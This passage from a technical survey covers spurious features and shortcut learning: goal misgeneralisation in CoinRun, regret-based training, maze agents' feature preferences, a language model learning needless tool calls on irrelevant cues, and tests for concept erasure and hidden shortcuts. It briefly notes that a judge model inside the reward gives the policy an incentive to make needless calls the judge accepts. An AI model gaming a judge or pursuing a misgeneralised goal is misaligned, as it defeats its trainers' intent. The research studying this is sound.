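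An input mask would not have had this effect. Covering the coin would remove the core feature, and covering the wall at the end of the level would remove a spurious feature that the agent doesn't need to see to keep running toward the wall. A policy that moves right whatever it sees doesn't depend on any input feature, so the earlier penalty U(f) is always zero for it and can't discourage it. A real CoinRun agent does have to look at obstacles, but it would also need to see them to reach the coin.

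To exclude the policy "move right", a designer has to require that the policy's behaviour change when the coin moves, which is the opposite of invariance. Checking this requires levels in which the coin has moved. The diversification method that Armstrong and colleagues tried on CoinRun also needed such levels, though it did not need rewards for them.

### Minimax-regret training

If a few varied levels help, it makes sense to have the agent practise on them more often. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek and others proposed a way to do this that doesn't require anyone to name the coin, the wall or any other feature. It relies on regret, the reward the best possible policy would earn on a level minus the reward the current policy earns.

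Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, and a policy that runs right gets every coin except that one. With a reward of 1 per coin, its average reward is 0.999, so training for a high average can improve it by at most 0.001. But its regret on the unusual level is 1, the largest possible, so training that minimises the largest regret cannot settle on this policy. In practice, such methods estimate the current policy's regret on different levels and train it more on those with high estimates. Regret is a better guide than low reward because an impossible level has low reward but no regret.

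Abdel Sadek and others proved that a policy with close to the maximum average reward can still pursue the wrong goal, but a policy with close to the minimax regret cannot. In small grid worlds, regret-based training was more robust than training on randomly chosen levels, although it did not always find the minimax policy.

Like group DRO, the approach concentrates on the cases where the model performs worst, but it doesn't need group labels. It requires a generator that can produce the unusual levels, because if every possible level has the coin at the far right, a policy that always runs right has no regret on any of them. The designer must also reward getting the coin rather than reaching the end of the level, and the method has to estimate the best achievable reward, which is hard outside simple games.

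### Which features a goal attaches to

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how to predict which goal an agent will learn when its training levels leave the goal ambiguous. The agents see a small maze and earn a reward for reaching an object, such as a red cross. Colour and shape predict the reward equally well, so the training data do not determine whether the goal is "red", "cross" or both.

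Brown and Young's main analysis covers 108 agents. Twelve trained on one object each, with a different combination of three colours and four shapes for each agent. The other 96 were copies of these that then trained on a second object. The researchers put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that were new to the agents. They recorded which object the agent reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

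The preferences were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score, like a chess rating. When they fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, the scores predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. In general, shape had more influence than colour. The cross was the strongest feature and black was the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But which one mattered more depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

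To explain the effect of a second stage, Brown and Young built a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its total to a fixed level and then stops. A simplified version, with equally strong features and a target of 1, works as follows:

| Value of | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
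|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Red and cross share the remaining 0.5 equally. The agent therefore values diamonds as much as before, values red more, and learns only half as much about crosses as it would have from scratch. Brown and Young found all three effects in their agents. Reversing the two stages would swap the values of diamond and cross, and they found that order mattered only when the two goals shared a feature.

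Psychologists call the weak learning about crosses "blocking", and the model closely resembles a 1972 theory of conditioning in animals. Blocking is also a problem when correcting a goal by further training. If the first stage has taught a policy to pursue a spurious feature, and that feature is still present in the second stage, further training puts little pressure on the policy to learn the core feature.

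The full model lets features differ in strength and affect one another. It has 57 fitted parameters for 298 agents (the extra agents were trained with a distracting object in the maze). It correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in 79% of cases, again excluding near-ties. When Brown and Young fitted it to single-stage agents alone, it still predicted the two-stage agents' preferences far better than chance. A version that ignored the order of the stages was almost as accurate overall, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

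All the agents were small convolutional networks that started from random weights, and each had one training run. The ranking of features may be weak evidence about other architectures. A language model, for instance, starts reinforcement learning with many associations from pretraining.

### Calling tools on an irrelevant cue

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can learn to act on a cue unrelated to its task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems. The model could search the web or run Python code, and they rewarded it for correct final answers. In each experiment, all the factual questions contained the same cue, such as a "[REFERENCE]" tag, a made-up web-index label, or an instruction to put the answer between tags.

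After training, the researchers gave the model maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how many percentage points the search rate rose when the cue was present. The training problems came from DeepMath, and GSM8K is a set of school problems that the model had not trained on.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with penalty | GSM8K, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
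| Web-index label | +19.9 | +39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reference tag | +7.7 | +20.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

The model searched on 40.1% of the school problems with the web-index label and 0.9% without it. A needless search doesn't always make the answer wrong, so the shortcut may not show up in accuracy. On DeepMath, the reference tag lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The answer tags lowered it by 8.6 points, but they also lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 3.6 points.

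Cues that suggest programming, such as a "[CODE]" tag, had no comparable effect when the researchers attached them to the maths problems. The model used Python on factual questions hardly more often with these cues than without them. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model never learned the maths task. During training, its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. If they are right, a cue can become linked to a tool only if training is reinforcing the use of that tool.

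When they also swapped the cues, adding programming cues to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model learned that task well. The meaning of the cue therefore matters too, much as Garcia and Koelling's rats linked illness with taste more readily than with light. The evidence about competence is weaker because it comes from only two tasks, which also differ in their tools. Training longer on maths, until the model improved, would be a more direct test.

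The shortcut depended on how consistently the cue appeared with factual questions. For the answer tags, searches on DeepMath rose by 12.1 points when 90% of the training questions with the cue were factual, by 11.7 points at 80%, and not at all at 70%. Each condition had a single training run of 30 steps, so the exact threshold could easily differ in other settings. A designer who already suspects a cue can easily counter the shortcut by adding the cue to some of the non-factual questions.

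The penalty in the table doesn't require anyone to identify the cue. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each tool call was necessary to answer the question, and the total reward is

R = (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls)

A correct answer therefore earns 0.5 if the model made one needless search and nothing if it made two. This penalty restricts an action instead of an input feature, so it also covers habits that don't depend on any feature, such as running right. It reduced the effect of every search cue to almost zero, and accuracy on the maths problems stayed about the same or improved.

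Yang and colleagues report the penalty's results only for maths problems, where searching is rarely useful. A model that had stopped searching would get the same search rates, so the results do not show whether the trained model still searched when a factual question required it. The judge is also part of the reward, which gives the policy an incentive to find needless calls that the judge accepts. Gradient routing avoids this incentive.

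## Testing whether the forbidden feature is still used

A restricted model may still reach the forbidden feature through a proxy, a leak or an incomplete edit, and its training loss won't reveal this. A designer can check in four steps:

1. Change only the forbidden feature in a set of inputs and measure how far the model's output moves.
2. Measure accuracy on data where the feature points to the wrong label.
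3. Search for other features that the model uses, including ones that nobody listed.
4. Repeat these tests after any further training.

Changing the feature gives a direct estimate of U(f), and accuracy on the contrary data shows how much any remaining dependence matters. Zhou and colleagues' γ, which measures how much environments differ, can help choose that data.

### Presence and use

Many researchers test a restriction by training a probe to predict the forbidden feature from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that information about the feature is present, but the network uses the feature only if changing it changes the output. Suppose one activation, b, encodes the bird, another, g, encodes the background, and the last layer outputs only b. A probe could predict the background perfectly from g, even though the background doesn't affect the output.

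A probe can even succeed when the network doesn't encode the feature separately. If 80% of the nurses in a dataset are women and 80% of the professors are men, a network that encodes only profession still lets a probe guess gender with 80% accuracy. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) observed a similar lower limit on accuracy when they trained a classifier on MultiNLI against an adversary that tried to detect negation words. The adversary's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on how well the label predicted negation, yet the classifier still relied on negation words.

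Kumar and colleagues also prove that a probe may rely on the core feature even when the forbidden feature would give it perfect accuracy. This happens because training tends toward max-margin solutions, an effect that Puli and colleagues studied. Suppose a representation has two numbers, p for profession (the core feature) and g for gender (the forbidden one). Half the women have g = 1 and p = 1, the other half have g = 3 and p = −1, and the men have the same values with the signs reversed. A gender probe that uses only g needs a weight of 1 to give everyone a margin of at least 1. A probe with a weight of 0.5 on both numbers also gives everyone a margin of 1, and its sum of squared weights is 0.5 instead of 1. Max-margin training minimizes that sum while keeping every margin at least 1, so it produces a probe that uses profession as well as gender.

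This is a problem for removal methods that depend on probes. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, projects out the direction it found, and repeats. In the example, the first round replaces p with (p − g)/2, so a classifier that used only p, and therefore ignored gender, now depends on gender.

Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, which a sound method should leave unchanged. On MultiNLI, repeated projection reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On synthetic sentences where the label and the concept agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds, and by then changing the concept moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before projection. Adversarial training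 also made some classifiers that had not used the concept start using it.

Their alternative to a probe is a spuriousness score,

ψ = |1 − A/A_clean|

where A is the model's accuracy on examples that contradict the spurious correlation. A_clean is the accuracy on the same examples of a classifier trained only on data with a single value of the concept. If A is 60% and A_clean is 80%, ψ is 0.25. The comparison matters because some of these examples may be hard for any model. On the synthetic sentences, where the researchers could also change the concept directly, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the resulting change in output.

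### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaces INLP's repeated projections with one exact edit. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. The edit that achieves this is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE changes the activations the least, on average, of all linear edits with this guarantee.

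The guarantee does not cover nonlinear use. Suppose an activation is 2 or −2 for women and 1 or −1 for men, with both signs equally common in each group. Both averages are zero, so the activation already passes the linear test, but its absolute value identifies gender perfectly. A later layer can compute that value with two ReLU neurons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests erased representations with nonlinear classifiers too. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose.

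Even a linear classifier can behave differently for women and men after the edit. In an experiment on biographies, one predicted people's professions from BERT's activations. For each profession, the researchers measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised it, then combined the gaps.

| | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
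| After erasing gender | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After re-fitting the classifier | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Testing only before the re-fitting would have overestimated the improvement almost threefold. A likely reason for the rebound is that the edit equalises the average activations for all women and all men, but activations can still differ by gender within a profession.

Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model relies on a concept, but the result depends on how much the erasure damages other features. Removing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, a language model from 2023, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions had no effect, so the model seems to use this information. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, probably because it also damaged other features.

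### The texture dispute

A bad test can also lead a designer to restrict the wrong feature. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and others made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane's shape with a clock's texture. They had people and ImageNet networks classify each picture. People tended to classify by shape, while convolutional networks tended to classify by texture. Kirichenko and colleagues' figure of 21% for decisions that followed shape came from a similar test. Many people came to believe that ImageNet networks rely on texture.

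Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that these cue-conflict pictures change too much at once. The added texture often includes colours and pieces of outline. It also fills the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose shapes. The test also shows only which of two conflicting cues the network follows, whereas a designer wants to know how much the network depends on each.

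Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the people and networks kept.

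| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

By this test, the basic network depends mainly on local shape. The same architecture did much better with modern training, so the dependence is not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

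However, the edits were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, this type of filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the pieces. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using cue conflicts to infer which features a network relies on than for a precise ranking of those features. The dispute is also partly about definitions, since a small piece of outline could count as either local shape or texture.

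A designer who believed the cue-conflict result might smooth the training images or pass them through an edge filter, but both methods leave local outlines in place. If the later study is right, the network would lose texture, which it used moderately, and keep local outlines, which it used most. It could then still use a shortcut based on a small outline, such as the outline of a hospital's tag.

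Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture than those trained on ordinary photographs, and networks trained on medical images depended more on colour. Texture may well be a core feature in the satellite tasks, and colour in the medical ones.

### Searching for shortcuts with UNMASK

The tests so far need somebody to name a feature. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this step for text classifiers:

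1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A screening test checks whether the classifier predicts a pattern's usual label too often on examples where that label is wrong.
4. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and another model checks the edits. The pattern counts as used if the edits reliably lower the classifier's probability for the usual label.

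On MultiNLI, the first two steps narrowed 625 candidates to ten patterns. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. The patterns included known shortcuts such as negation words and word overlap between the two sentences. Reducing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by 11 to 15 percentage points.

The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label was a word like "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other. It failed the last step for both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily use a correlation in the data. But removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average. The pattern appears in only 1% of the contradictory pairs, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm that the models used it.

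A designer can also use the verified patterns instead of hand-made group labels when retraining the last layer. On CivilComments, this raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues achieved with human labels. The patterns covered all but two of the dataset's eight demographic groups, "male" and "female".

The pattern with the largest effect on CivilComments was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably core features of a toxic comment. UNMASK can show that a classifier uses a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether the classifier should use it.

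As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the pipeline on film reviews, where sentiment words predict the label because they express it. None of the 13 patterns they tested counted as used. They regard this as the correct result, since the words are part of the task. But a review usually contains several words with the same sentiment, so removing some might barely change the output even if the classifier relied on all of them.

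UNMASK cannot find a shortcut that a short program can't express, such as a topic or a writing style. The edits can change other properties of the text, and they often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than that of any one pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The researchers also ran the first two steps on RewardBench 2 and found that preferences were linked to length, formatting and apologetic refusals. They didn't test a reward model, so these results describe only the data.

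Other searches target features that a person would be unlikely to name. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) looks for small sets of spatial frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a category. In a ResNet-50, it found strong shortcuts for categories including airliners, zebras and container ships. Repeated searches found different frequencies but similar visible textures.

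A search for the neurons behind a network's prediction can depend heavily on the example images. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the neurons behind "African crocodile" that also selected a neuron for birds. Its method repeats the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the neurons that nearly every search selects. This can exclude a cue that appears in a few images, but not one that appears in all of them.

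### When one shortcut hides another

Removing one shortcut can make a model worse on examples where another shortcut is misleading. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, reported this effect on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and a second object are shortcuts for the type of car. Reward bias substitution is a similar problem in reward models.

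*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers a simple explanation using a linear model, in which a classifier is right when its total score for the correct label is positive. The core feature adds 1.5, while the background adds or subtracts 1 and a watermark adds or subtracts 2, depending on whether they point to the correct label. If only the watermark is misleading, the score is 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5, so the answer is right. Removing the background lowers the score to −0.5, which makes the answer wrong. If both are misleading, removing the background raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, but the answer is still wrong. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy for other groups.

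In this example, the classifier relies on the watermark as much as before, but it can no longer use the background. A fall in accuracy therefore does not prove that it relies more on the watermark. A designer can test this by measuring how much reversing the watermark changes the score, both before and after the restriction.

Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with both shortcuts, using edited photographs to train networks to ignore one or both.

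| Shortcut removed | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not given | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not given | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | not given | not given | 98.2% |

The effect was much larger in pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts. Removing four of the shortcuts lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. The paper is a preprint, and its author used AI tools to develop the theory and run the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

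Training data with several shortcuts does not always produce a worse model than data with one. In *MiMu* (2025), models trained on ImageNet photographs with both background and watermark shortcuts performed better and relied less on the background than models trained with only the background shortcut.

A designer should test unlisted features as well as the restricted one, before and after the restriction, because the outcome depends on which shortcuts remain. The test should measure the model's score rather than its category. For example, if eight shortcuts and the core feature each add 1 to the score, reversing one shortcut lowers the total from 9 to 7 but leaves the category unchanged. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, a test that counted category changes found none of them in three of five runs, while a test based on scores found all eight.

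The edits also need checking, because a model can seem to ignore the background if most of the edits leave it in place. When Alavi used an image generator to change backgrounds, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Large edits can also move the score for irrelevant reasons, so it is fairer to compare them with a placebo, such as replacing one lake with another. The test wrongly flagged 10 of 30 placebos when the controls were ordinary edits such as cropping and small colour changes, but none when the controls were placebos.

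Mistaken edits do further harm if the designer trains on them. With only the background shortcut removed, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the training edits had swapped the bird but kept the old label.

Some shortcuts become visible only after the model stops using a stronger one. In one run, Alavi's search found the watermark only in its second round, after further training had removed the background shortcut. The paper also gives an upper bound on a model's error under the tested edits. On the bird photographs, the bound was 7.8–8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6–1.8%. The bound does not cover shortcuts outside the tested set or several edits applied to the same picture.
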